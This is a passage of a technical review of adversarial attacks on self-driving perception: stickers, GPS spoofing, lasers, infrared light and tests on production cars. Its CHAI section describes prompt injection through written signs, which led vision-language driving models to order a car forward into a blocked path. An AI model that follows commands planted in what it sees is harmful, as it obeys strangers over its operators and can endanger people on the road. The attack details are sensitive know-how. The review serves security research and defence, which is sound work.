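The researchers computed the perturbations on the first classifier, so the results on the second show how well the attack transfers. The second classifier's high figures on the road come from the best posters. On image files, without that selection, only 14.28% of altered logos, 7.14% of altered real signs and 3.33% of altered blank signs transferred. Both classifiers were also trained on the same German images, which helps the attacker.

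Another experiment suggests that training on altered signs protects less well against altered logos than against altered signs. The researchers retrained the classifier on a mixture of ordinary signs and signs altered with the sign method. On image files, the attack success rate against real signs fell from 54.34% to 2.53%. The success rate with logos fell sharply, but only to 11.42%.

Few other researchers have tried this approach. Of the 19 attacks that Pavlitska and colleagues list, only the two by Sitawarin's team start from logos or blank signs. Others have since tried appearing attacks on production cars.

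### A correct box does not support the label

Engineers usually train the classifier only on crops that contain signs, so it may never learn from the detector's false alarms. If the detector was trained on the single class "sign", its confidence can't support the final label, although it can look like support in operation.

Suppose the detector boxes 95% of stop signs and 95% of speed limit signs. By Bayes' rule, a box multiplies the odds of "stop" against "speed limit" by 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, so it doesn't change them. Now suppose the detector also reports shapes, and reports an octagon for 95% of stop signs but only 1% of speed limit signs. An octagon would multiply the odds in favour of "stop" by 0.95 / 0.01 = 95. If the classifier labelled the crop as a speed limit sign, the octagon would be a good reason to doubt that label.

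The pipeline that Sitawarin's team built had some of this information but didn't use it. It accepted the altered round logo as a stop sign, even though stop signs are octagonal. The circle finder might well box a real octagon too, so a useful shape check would need a more precise measurement. Even that would not catch a round logo altered to look like a German speed limit sign, which is also round.

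The rolling-shutter attack exploited the same gap on real signs. Its stripes changed the label but hardly moved the box. In a separate-classifier pipeline, a well-placed box helps the attacker because the crop sent to the classifier then contains the whole perturbation. *DARTS* mentions that lidar or radar might reveal a conflict between a reported sign and its surroundings, but leaves this for future work.

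### When a map chooses where to look

Traffic-light systems often add a stage before the detector. *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*, an early paper from Google, describes methods the team used to map the positions of more than four thousand lights. A car can use such a map to predict where each light will appear in its camera image. TIER IV's *Detection*, a design document for traffic-light software, gives a practical reason for the added stage: one image may contain many lights, and only a few of them apply to the car.

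*Robust Traffic Light and Arrow Detection Using Digital Map* describes the usual order, in which the software uses the map to select a region, finds candidate lights there, and finally determines their state. PIX Moving's *Traffic Light Detection* describes the same order for Autoware, an open-source driving platform.

Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception* describes how version 2.0 of Baidu's platform reads traffic lights. The map stores four points on the boundary of each light. The software uses the car's position to calculate where those points should appear in the image, then searches a larger region around them to allow for errors. A detector finds the lights in that region, and a classifier gives each box a probability for each of red, yellow, green and black. If the highest probability is too low, the system reports black, meaning uncertain. If the detector finds no light, the system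 reports "unknown".

An error in the car's position moves the search region. In a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an object X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears 2,000 × X / Z pixels from the centre of the image. Suppose a red light is 50 metres ahead and a green light at the next junction is 100 metres ahead, both 4 metres to the right. The red light appears 160 pixels right of centre and the green light 80. A search region 200 pixels wide, centred on the predicted position of the red light, runs from 60 to 260 pixels right of centre. Both lights are inside it, and the system chooses the red one because it is closer to the prediction.

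Suppose the positioning system places the car 3 metres too far to the right. The software then calculates that the red light should be 1 metre to the side, or 40 pixels from the centre, and searches from −60 to 140 pixels. The red light is outside this search region, but the green one is inside. With an error of 5 metres, the region runs from −140 to 60 pixels and contains neither light.

Tang, Shen and Chen (2021), in *Fooling Perception via Location*, produced this effect in Apollo 5.0 by giving it false GPS positions in a driving simulator. They ran each setting five times. With a sideways error of 2 metres or less, the red light stayed in the region and the car stopped. With errors of 3 to 4.5 metres, the car ran the red light in at least four of the five runs, and in all five at 3 metres. With larger errors, the detector found no light and the car stopped, as Apollo's designers intended.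 For the same reason, an error of 5 metres made the car stop at a green light in every run.

The simulation shows that the design is vulnerable, but it is weaker evidence about cars on the road. The researchers inserted the false positions directly into the software rather than transmitting a radio signal. They also assumed a car that relies on GPS alone, whereas most highly automated cars combine it with lidar. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work that shifted the position calculated from both by as much as 10 metres, but they had not yet combined the two attacks, and they did not test Autoware.

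### Light that changes the colour

Other attacks change the colour that the classifier reads, without altering the search region. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rolling Colors*, tested the laser attack mentioned earlier, which uses the camera's rolling shutter to put a coloured stripe over the traffic light in the image. The attack works only if the detector still finds the light. A stripe that covered the whole housing barely lowered the detector's confidence, but one whose edge cut across the housing often lowered it sharply.

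The researchers first tested stationary cameras, using a traffic light with lamps half the normal diameter. They had no map of the site, so they gave Apollo the search region by hand. Across five cameras, Apollo classified a red light as green in 20.3% of cases and failed to detect it in 32.7%, which means it misclassified about 30% of the red lights it detected. It classified a green light as red in 41.9% of cases and missed it in 36.5%, so it misclassified about 66% of the green lights it detected. The most vulnerable camera used a sensor thought to be the one in Tesla cars, though the researchers did not test Tesla's software. With this camera, the average rates across Apollo and a second recognition system were 30% for red to green and 86.25% for green to red.

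They then aimed the laser by hand from the roadside, 40 to 80 metres from a car moving at up to 20 km/h, and kept the beam on the camera in 77 of 88 trials. The attack turned red into green in 16 of 38 trials and green into red in 9 of 50. When they replayed their best results in a simulator, the car controlled by Apollo began to move or brake within half a second of the change. In some cases it ran a red light or stopped in the middle of a junction.

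Apollo 2.0 has a final step that checks the traffic light's colour over time, but it would give little protection because it passes on a definite red or green at once, including a confident false green. According to Apollo's documentation, the step falls back on an earlier colour only when the classifier returns black or "unknown". It also changes a yellow that follows red back to red, because yellow should come only after green.

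In *On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks*, Bhupathiraju, Sugawara and colleagues (2024) aimed the laser at the traffic light instead of the car's camera, so they did not have to track the car. Older traffic lights have a reflector behind each coloured lens that scatters the laser light, so a lens can look lit when its bulb is off.

The researchers tested the colour classifiers from Apollo and Autoware and a third that they had trained on American traffic lights. When the traffic light was working, visible laser light made Apollo's classifier label red as green and green as red. Autoware's classifier labelled green as a type of red signal but never red as green. The third classifier labelled red as green only under infrared light. When the traffic light was off, a green laser on the green lens made all three classifiers label the light green.

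In a test with a moving camera, the attack made the system misread green lights in 100% of cases and red lights in 86%. The camera moved at only 2.6 km/h, so this is weak evidence about normal traffic. Bhupathiraju and colleagues also describe an earlier attack that used infrared light and a fake housing to create a traffic light where none existed. The map stage can also protect the car from this kind of attack, because a system that searches only where its map records a light would ignore the fake unless it stood close to a real one.

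There is less research on traffic lights than on signs. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) notes that attacks on the neural networks themselves have received much less attention. It describes one on Apollo that altered pixels across the whole image. A missed light, a misplaced box or a wrong colour each counted as a success, so the combined success rate doesn't show whether the detector or the classifier failed.

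### If the classifier never misread a real sign

These attacks can succeed even when the classifier labels every ordinary sign correctly. The classifier in *DARTS* correctly labelled all 22 of the unaltered high-resolution signs, yet more than half of the attack's attempts on them succeeded. A much better classifier might label every real sign correctly even after someone had altered it, which would defeat the stickers and the edge patches. But every label on its list would still be wrong for logos and blank discs, so the system would also need a way to reject unfamiliar inputs.

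A deceptive sign can also work against a perfect classifier. *DARTS* describes signs made by lenticular printing, which puts a sheet of narrow lenses over two interleaved pictures so that a viewer sees a different one from each angle. The researchers fixed three such signs to an indoor surface and photographed them from three heights. Each time, the pipeline correctly reported the sign visible from that height. A driver and a camera at different heights could therefore see different signs. The tests used only still photographs taken from 1.9 metres away, and in traffic the viewing angles would change as the car approached.

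The false-position attack would also still work, because the green light at the next junction really is green. It would work even with a perfect detector, because the red light lies outside the region the detector searches.

The laser attacks are a less clear case. When a laser lights the green lens while the red bulb is on, the camera records two lit lamps, but Apollo's classifier has no label for that. When the laser casts a stripe across the whole housing, a better classifier might infer the true colour from the position of the brightest lamp. But if the laser saturates the pixels over both lamps, no classifier could recover the colour from that frame.

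## Whether a single network removes the weakness

A result from 2018 is evidence that merging the classifier into the detector would not remove the weakness. One of the ShapeShifter signs often made Faster R-CNN, which has no separate classifier, report a person. But a merged design does change what an attacker has to do, and some of the changes help the defender.

### One network for boxes and labels

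A single network never isolates the sign in a crop. In one version of Faster R-CNN, each feature can draw on an area 228 pixels wide, and the stop sign that filled 51% of the classifier's crop in the earlier example covers only 3% of that area. The attacker can't alter the pole, the verge or the junction beyond, which may still indicate a stop sign. The 3% exaggerates the benefit, though, because pixels near the middle of the area usually affect a feature much more than those at its edge.

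The network also computes the box and the label from shared features, so one perturbation can change both. In the earlier YOLO example, a confidence of 0.54 and a class probability of 84.4% gave "stop" a score of 0.46. Suppose the detector reports anything that scores above 0.25. If a perturbation gives "speed limit 45" a class probability of 72% and leaves the confidence unchanged, the score is 0.39 and the system reports the false limit. If it also cuts the confidence to 0.30, the score is 0.22 and the system reports nothing.

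An attacker who wants a false label therefore has to change the class probabilities without lowering the box's confidence. Hiding a sign is easier, because the network multiplies the two numbers and modest drops in both can be enough. A confidence of 0.40 and a class probability of 60% give 0.24, which is below the threshold. This may partly explain why the "person" sign hid the stop sign in more frames than it produced the label "person".

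An attacker who has the weights of a single network can put the box and the label into one loss and get the gradient for both in one backward pass. The same joint attack on a pipeline with a separate classifier requires copies of both networks. A whole network is harder to imitate than a crop classifier, but an attacker can start from a trained detector such as YOLO, which anyone can download.

### Near-infrared light against both designs

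In a study that appeared at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2026, Zimmer and colleagues attacked both separate classifiers and single networks. They shone an infrared lamp at a sign through a transparent film printed with small squares. The camera records a shift in colour, mostly towards red, where the light reaches the sign, and the normal colour where the squares block it. To a person, the sign looks ordinary. The pattern of squares is meant to let the attacker control which wrong label the sign gets, since the spinning infrared display described earlier gave its users little control over this.

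The researchers assumed black-box access with scores, which they suggest an attacker might get through a car's debug interface. They also mention that a car's owner could watch the dashboard, but this would not provide the probabilities their search needs. In their conference slides, they also assume that the camera has no infrared filter and that the car relies on vision alone.

The search uses no gradient. It starts with squares in random positions, moves some of them, queries the model and keeps the new arrangement only if the loss has fallen. For a targeted attack, the loss is the highest probability among the other labels minus the probability of the target. If a stop sign gets 84.4% for "stop" and 11.4% for the target, "speed limit 45", the loss starts at 0.73, and the attack succeeds once it drops below zero. To hide a sign from a detector, the search lowers the highest class probability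 until it is below the detection threshold.

Zimmer and colleagues set five goals for the attacker, which they call scenarios. In three, the attacker tries to produce a specific wrong label. In the fourth, any wrong label counts, and in the fifth, the attacker tries to hide the sign. The table gives results on image files with simulated infrared light. The light falling on the sign is given in lux, from 10 (near darkness) to 5,000 (a bright outdoor scene). Each cell gives the figure for the first model in its row, then the second.

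| Goal | Models | Success at 10 lux | Average queries at 10 lux | Success at 5,000 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any speed limit to the lowest | GTSRB and LISA classifiers | 96.1%, 100% | 128, 16 | 4.7%, 62.8% |
| Any speed limit to the highest | GTSRB and LISA classifiers | 99.9%, 100% | 28, 31 | 10.4%, 56.8% |
| Stop to a speed limit | GTSRB and LISA classifiers | 76.4%, 98.5% | 376, 91 | 1.3%, 25.8% |
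| Any sign to any wrong label | GTSRB and LISA classifiers | 95.1%, 98.0% | 68, 72 | 28.6%, 40.8% |
| Any sign to no sign | YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN | 100%, 100% | 3, 5 | 84.5%, 56.3% |

Turning a stop sign into a speed limit sign was the hardest goal, probably because the two look different. Ambient light mattered more than the choice of goal. Outdoor daylight often exceeds 10,000 lux, so on these figures the attack is suited to dusk, night and covered car parks.

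The single networks look weaker in the table partly because they faced a different goal. The researchers tested the separate classifiers only on the first four goals and the detectors only on the fifth, hiding the sign, which was easier under this light. When they placed the squares at random, with one query and no search, they hid the sign from YOLOv8 in 67% of cases on average, while the same method made the GTSRB classifier err in 45%. YOLOv8 was also not a strong detector before the attack, with an mAP@50 of 64.9%, and the researchers had trained it on only nine types of sign. A fair test would try to make both designs misread the same stop signs as the same speed limits.

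The hiding result doesn't favour the separate-classifier pipeline either, because that pipeline also starts with a detector. If infrared light can hide a sign from YOLOv8, it can probably hide one from a detector trained on the single class "sign".

About 93% of the patterns computed on either detector transferred to the other, hiding the sign from it too, although the researchers had trained the two detectors on different datasets. Between four classifiers trained on the same German images, 56% to 77% of the patterns transferred. These results are a reason to doubt that a single network is safe from an attacker who has only a surrogate, but the attacker's goal was again easier against the detectors.

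The spinning-display tests came closer to a direct comparison, because classifiers and detectors were tested on the same lit signs and any wrong label counted. Faster R-CNN did better than most of the classifiers, but Kühr and colleagues had chosen the display's position by querying two classifiers, so the detectors were tested only against a transferred attack.

### The same light from a moving car

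For the physical tests, Zimmer and colleagues chose one pair of signs for each goal, such as a 100 km/h limit to be misclassified as 30, and made ten patterns for each pair. They used expectation over transformation and allowed up to 2,500 queries per pattern. The light on the sign was about 1,000 lux. They drove past the sign in a car park, starting 30 metres away.

| Goal | Standing camera, outdoors | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
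|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit to the lowest | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit to the highest | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop to a speed limit | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong label | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| No sign reported | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

The first column counts patterns, so each step of 10 points is one pattern. The other two count video frames. These are strong results for a targeted attack from a moving car. The lamp alone didn't cause them, since the classifier still labelled the signs correctly when the lamp had no pattern in front of it.

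The figures are limited evidence about a whole vehicle. For safety reasons, the researchers did not test above 30 km/h, a speed at which a car covers the 30 metres in 3.6 seconds. They scored cropped frames and name no detector that ran before the classifiers, so the first four rows measure how often the classifier errs on a crop, not how often a whole pipeline would. Results also varied with viewing position. In indoor tests, the success rate of the attack that raised a speed limit fell from 100% to 50% or 60% at some combinations of distance and angle.

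Zimmer and colleagues tested only open models and public datasets. They reported their findings to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and OnSemi, but did not test those companies' systems.

### What companies have disclosed about their designs

Whether these results apply to cars on the road depends partly on the cars' design. Designs described in publications from 2025 and 2026 range from separate modules to networks that turn camera images into driving commands.

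Mobileye supplies camera systems to many carmakers. Its July 2025 post *Compound AI* describes a modular approach that breaks autonomy into sensing, planning and acting, each with a "dedicated model (or models)". This division doesn't establish whether sensing itself contains a detector and a separate sign classifier. A 2024 Mobileye press release, reposted by wallstreet-online as *Mobileye EyeQ6 Lite Launches to Speed ADAS Upgrades Worldwide*, shows that sign reading had moved beyond a short list of labels. The company's chip could read phrases on signs, such as one limiting a speed restriction to weekday mornings.

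Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has moved away from small modules and now prefers a few large models. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the industry once used separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and tell when a light turned green. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains how Waymo's large models fit together. An encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects, their attributes and embeddings (learned lists of numbers). A vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini interprets rare situations. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and plans the car's path. Training can adjust all these parts together, so the design is close to a shared network with several outputs.

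Waymo acknowledges in its 2026 post that the cameras still have to read signs and the colours of traffic lights. A separate layer in Waymo's system checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, but it can catch a path based on a misread sign only if it gets the sign's meaning from another source, such as the map. Waymo doesn't explain where the layer gets this information, and its 2025 post lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the same decoder that plans the path.

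Tesla describes the most unified design of the three. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page about the regulatory approval of its driver-assistance system, FSD (Supervised), says the system's core is a neural network trained to imitate good human driving. According to the page, an understanding of traffic rules and signals emerges from this training. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that the company's head of AI software contrasted this design with rivals' systems, which separate perception, planning and control. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* lists identifying stop signs and traffic lights as a feature, but this feature could come from the one large network or from a separate module.

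Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) also names Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo told Axios that purely end-to-end systems did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates.

These descriptions don't show whether any of the three companies currently sends cropped signs to a separate classifier. They also omit the sign labels, crop sizes and confidence thresholds that an attacker would want to imitate. Waymo and Tesla are moving away from separate classifiers, which makes attacks on cropped-sign classifiers less representative of their newest systems. This trend is weaker evidence about ordinary cars, where a camera may do little more than show a speed limit on the dashboard.

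An end-to-end network may have no sign label for an attacker to flip, but the attacker can target the driving instead. *AD²* (2026) tested end-to-end driving agents in a simulator with the kind of image corruption that sound waves or electromagnetic interference can cause in a camera. Corrupting only some of the frames made the agents drive significantly worse. Those attacks interfere with the camera rather than the sign, so the results don't show how an end-to-end car would respond to a sticker on a sign.

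### When a sign gives the car an instruction

Researchers have started to test ordinary adversarial patches on vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) describes a search for patches that needs only a driving model's outputs, and *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines how attacks transfer from one such model to another. Because these models can also read, an attacker may be able to mislead them with text in the scene instead of a patch.

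*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that puts plain written commands on signs. One target was DriveLM, a research system that gives a vision-language model six camera images, asks it a series of questions about the scene and then asks for an action, such as braking or turning left. In one test scene, a car waits at a crossing while people walk in front of it, and the attacker holds up a sign with a command to proceed.

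A simple sign often failed. In one example the model stopped for the pedestrians despite the command, but followed the same word in different colours. The researchers therefore automated the search for effective signs. They used a language model to propose short commands, test them on the target model and refine them based on the results. A second search then chose the best combination of wording and colours. The attacker did not need the target model's weights, but had to be able to query it and know the instructions its developers had given it.

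With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the vision-language model, DriveLM output the attacker's chosen action in 81.8% of cases on the images used to design the signs. On new images the rate was 81.9%, compared with 2.1% without a sign. With InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, the rate on new images was 51.3%, but it was 33.1% even without a sign, so the signs had less effect than the 51.3% suggests.

The team also tested printed signs with a small robotic vehicle. A second vehicle blocked its path, so the correct command was to stop. They put the sign on or beside the second vehicle and counted how often the model output a command to go forward.

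| Model | No sign | Sign on the other vehicle | Sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

Burbano and colleagues scored these answers on photographs taken by the robot's camera in varied positions and lighting, so the percentages are rates of unsafe commands, not collisions. The models were general-purpose products not adapted for driving, and none of the tests used a production car. The researchers expect that training a model for driving would not by itself remove the problem, but they did not test this.

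In the robot test, GPT-4o recognised the vehicle in front, read the sign correctly and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but then treated the sign as evidence that going forward was safe. This fault differs from a wrong class label because the model perceived the scene correctly and erred by accepting an instruction from someone with no authority to give it. The 2017 stickers, by contrast, made the classifier misread a sign that people could still read.

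Better vision therefore doesn't prevent these attacks and may make them more likely to succeed. Burbano and colleagues attribute the higher success rates on GPT-4o to its superior text recognition. A classifier with a fixed list of labels has trouble with logos, but it can't follow a written command because it has no label for one. Yet a driverless car can't ignore writing, since it has to obey the signs that road workers hold up.

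Waymo uses a vision-language model, so the question is relevant to cars on the road. Its system differs from DriveLM in that the model supplies hints about unusual scenes while faster components handle immediate control. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* also describes Waymo's system as a hybrid. *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) reports that Mobileye is developing a slower layer for contextual reasoning above its immediate driving decisions. Neither company's design gives the slower component sole control of the car, which may limit what a written command could do.

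### Which exposures come from the split

Three of the weaknesses described so far come from the split: an attacker can imitate the classifier alone, the pipeline doesn't check the label against what the detector found, and a classifier trained only on signs labels every crop as a sign. Merging the networks should reduce all three, although no study covered here has measured by how much.

Merging the detector and classifier into a single network doesn't remove the basic sensitivity to small, well-chosen changes in the input. Printed patterns and backdoors have both worked against single networks. Infrared light and rolling-shutter stripes alter what the camera records, so they reach any model that uses the image.

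Models that process language have a separate weakness because they can obey written commands. Replacing a sign classifier with a vision-language model could make a false speed limit harder to produce but also give strangers a new way to give the car instructions.

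## What happened when attacks were tried on production cars

Car companies disclose little about how their sign readers work, so researchers have to drive a car past an altered sign to find out whether an attack works, and few have done so. Wang and colleagues list six earlier studies that used printed patterns to hide or fake a sign in physical tests. Only two included a production car, and each tested a single car model.

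### Two early tests

Attempts to make a production car misclassify a sign go back to 2019, when Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues published *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. They started from the pipeline that Sitawarin's team had built and computed perturbations on their own small classifiers, trained on eight German speed limits. They restricted the changes to shades of grey so that an altered sign would look worn or faded by the sun.

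The researchers expected fewer than 5% of the signs to transfer to a car, and printing hundreds of them would have been slow and expensive. So they displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away at a range of angles, and ran the photographs through a second classifier with a different architecture. It misclassified about 100 candidates in more than 90% of the positions from which it classified the unaltered sign correctly. The researchers hand-picked the signs to print from this group.

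The researchers then drove a production car around a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded the sign reader's output from the car's internal data network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the sign reader, and they did so on almost every lap. This is direct evidence that a perturbation computed on a cropped-sign classifier can fool a production car. However, it comes from one car, and the 40% applies only to signs that had already passed two rounds of selection.

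The success rate also depends on what counts as success. Sometimes the car's system froze for about a minute, which the researchers counted as a success. When the system didn't react to a sign at all, they counted it as a failure, although an attacker trying to hide the sign would have succeeded.

A much simpler attack became better known through *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a post by the computer-security company McAfee. According to Dark Reading's *Researchers Fool Smart Car Camera with a 2-Inch Piece of Electrical Tape*, the researchers began with an in-house classifier, then confused a Mobileye camera with four stickers, and eventually found that a short strip of black tape was enough. TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding* reports that the tape lengthened the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign, and that the cameras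 in a 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X read the sign as 85.

The cruise control in both cars used the camera's reading. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reported that the cars sped up by 50 mph, while TechSpot wrote more cautiously that the cruise control accelerated towards the false limit.

Mobileye replied that a person could have misread the sign too, and that it had not designed the camera for full autonomy. It also told Fortune (2020) that autonomous vehicles would not rely on sensing alone. McAfee had informed Mobileye and Tesla in the autumn of 2019. Mobileye indicated that newer versions of its camera handled these cases, and Tesla did not plan to fix the older hardware.

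Mobileye's first point is fair. A 3 with a longer middle bar looks a little like an 8, so the test is poor evidence about altered signs that people would still read correctly. It is better evidence about the effects of a wrong label, which in this case changed the car's speed.

### Thirty combinations on a car-park roof

Neither test could show how common the weakness was. Wang and colleagues tested four car models from four brands and presented their work at NDSS in February 2025. They name five candidates, the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they used. They call the cars C1 to C4. C1 recognizes only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognize only speed limit signs, and C2 recognizes both.

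Wang and colleagues chose hiding attacks because these would defeat the purpose of a sign reader. They used the three published ones that had transferred between models in physical tests: the stickers that Eykholt and colleagues designed for YOLO, and the attacks from *Seeing isn't Believing* and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. None of the teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. On the original models, two of the rebuilt attacks performed about as well as published and the third performed better.

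The researchers computed three attacks on each of two surrogates, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns for each sign. These tests did not repeat those of Morgulis and colleagues, who had used a separate classifier, because both surrogates are single networks. Two cars read stop signs and three read the 25 mph limit, so there were 30 combinations of pattern and car.

The researchers ran the tests on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They started each car about 50 metres from the sign, too far away for the car to detect an unaltered one, and drove past at 5 mph, the site's speed limit. They repeated every combination three times. An attack counted as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which meant before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign.

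The cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run. Of the 30 combinations, 28 never hid the sign. The other two, both with the stop sign on C2, hid it in all three runs. One used the stickers by Eykholt and colleagues, computed on Faster R-CNN, and the other used the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*, computed on YOLOv5.

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the three original papers. The published rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The stickers had the lowest published rate, 18.9%, and succeeded once. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* reported the highest rate, 89.8%, and success against one unnamed car, but its attack failed in every run on all four cars.

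The gap between 6.67% and 51.6% looks larger than it is because the two figures count different things. The original papers mostly counted video frames, whereas Wang and colleagues counted whole drives, and an attack could fail on a drive because it failed in a few frames. Each combination was also run only three times. An attack that works on 63% of drives would fail three times in a row about one time in 20, so 0 out of 3 can't rule out a fairly effective attack. The combined evidence is much stronger, because all 84 runs of the 28 unsuccessful combinations failed.

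Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it includes every car sold by five brands, although the researchers tested one model from each of four.

### Signs that stay in memory

In the tests, the cars' displays did not follow the camera from moment to moment. C2 kept showing a stop sign until the car had passed it. The three cars that read speed limits displayed a new limit only when the car was halfway past the sign, which makes sense because the limit doesn't apply before then.

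To find out what the cars stored, the researchers parked each one, held up a sign ahead of it for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 always behaved as if the sign were still there. C2 cleared its stop sign only when it passed the spot, and all three cars displayed the speed limit there. C1 never retained the sign.

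Ordinary frame-to-frame tracking usually keeps an object for less than three seconds after the detector loses it. Wang and colleagues call the longer-lasting design spatial memorization, because the car drops the sign after passing its position, not after a fixed time.

With this design, an attack meant to hide a sign has to work at every moment when the car could store it, because one second of clear detection can be enough. An attack meant to make a false sign appear has to work only once. Suppose an attack never works in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half. Its average success is 50% whichever goal it has, but it would always fail to hide a sign, because the car would store the sign in the far half, and it would always succeed in making a false one appear.

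### From frames to drives

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two measures that other researchers can calculate without a car. Let d be the distance from which a system detects an ordinary sign, v the car's speed and t the time the system needs to store a sign. The approach then contains

m = d / (v·t)

chances to store it. Researchers usually measure an attack over n stretches of road, and f_i is the share of frames in stretch i in which the attack succeeds. The measures for a hiding attack (SysHA) and an appearing attack (SysAA) are

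SysHA = Π f_i^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − f_i)^(m/n)

The symbol Π means multiplying the terms for all n stretches. The exponent m/n adjusts for the number of chances in each stretch. If a stretch is long enough for the car to store the sign twice, its success rate counts twice.

If a drive has five stretches and an attack gets one chance in each, with a 50% success rate throughout, a hiding attack must succeed all five times, which happens on 0.5⁵ = 3.1% of drives. An appearing attack needs to succeed only once, so it works on 1 − 0.5⁵ = 96.9% of drives. Averaging over frames would give 50% for both. When the success rates are equal, hiding is never easier than appearing, because an attack that succeeds at every chance has also succeeded at least once.

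Multiplying the rates assumes that success at one chance doesn't make success at the next more likely. On a real approach the chances are probably linked, because the print, the light and the car's software stay the same. At the other extreme, an attack might work either throughout a drive or not at all. With a 50% rate, hiding and appearing would then each succeed on half of all drives. The likely range is therefore 3.1% to 50% for hiding and 50% to 96.9% for appearing. All 30 combinations in the car tests gave the same result three times in a row, which suggests that the outcome depended mainly on the pattern and the car, and very little on random variation.

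The measures also treat the share of frames in which an attack succeeds as its chance of success over a whole storage period. If an attack failed in half the frames, a camera that takes 20 frames a second would almost certainly get at least one clear view within a second. Manufacturers don't publish how many clear frames a car needs, so it is unclear whether one would be enough. To deal with this, Wang and colleagues average their results over storage times from 0.05 seconds (one frame at that rate) to 1 second.

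The SysHA results for the three hiding attacks are based on printed stop signs filmed outdoors and assumed speeds of 25 to 35 mph. The transfer columns are averages over six research models.

| Attack | Frames, weights known | SysHA, weights known | Frames, transfer | SysHA, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
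| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Two of the attacks do badly at some distances even when the attacker has the model's weights. The stickers by Eykholt and colleagues hid the sign in every frame beyond 25 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres.

When the attacker knew the model's weights, the appearing attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* succeeded in about a third as many frames as the paper's hiding attack, but its SysAA was 87.6%, almost twice the hiding attack's 45.1%. Refinements matter less for appearing attacks. A design meant to make false signs work at more distances raised the share of successful frames by about 22 percentage points but raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

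### What memory leaves unexplained

Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorization may be a major reason the attacks did so badly on real cars, but their own results only partly fit this explanation.

| Car | Sign | Keeps the sign in memory | Patterns that hid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
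| C4 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |

C1 resisted every attack without spatial memorization, so something else must protect it. If memorization were the main protection, C1 should have been the easiest car to fool. Both successful attacks were on C2, which does have memorization. This doesn't mean that memorization helps a hiding attack, because even if C1 and C2 were equally vulnerable, both successes would fall on C2 by chance 23% of the time.

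The scoring may partly explain this. An attack on a stop sign counted as a failure if the car displayed the sign at any point before passing it, even if the pattern had hidden the sign for most of the approach. The same rule applied to C1.

The low speed also made the attacks less likely to succeed. Suppose a car detects signs from 30 metres, needs one second to store them, and faces an attack that works 90% of the time at each chance the car has to store a sign. The car has about 2.2 chances at 30 mph and about 13.4 at 5 mph, so SysHA falls from 79% to 24% at the lower speed. The same attack might therefore succeed more often at ordinary traffic speeds, although motion blur and a changing view could reduce its effect.

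The simplest remaining explanation is that the cars' networks differ from the surrogates. Carmakers use private training data and may tune their systems separately for each type of sign. Wang and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why C2 was vulnerable only on stop signs, but they could not check it from outside the car. They could largely rule out maps as an explanation, because no map would contain a temporary sign on a car-park roof.

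These tests did not include misclassification attacks, the usual kind of attack on a separate classifier. The effect of memory on such attacks depends on whether a later label replaces an earlier one. Suppose a car approaches a 30 km/h sign and its classifier reads 80 from far away but 30 from close up. A car that keeps the first label would display 80, and one that accepts the latest would display 30. An attacker would need to know which design the car uses before deciding where along the approach the perturbation has to work.

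### A false sign on two production systems

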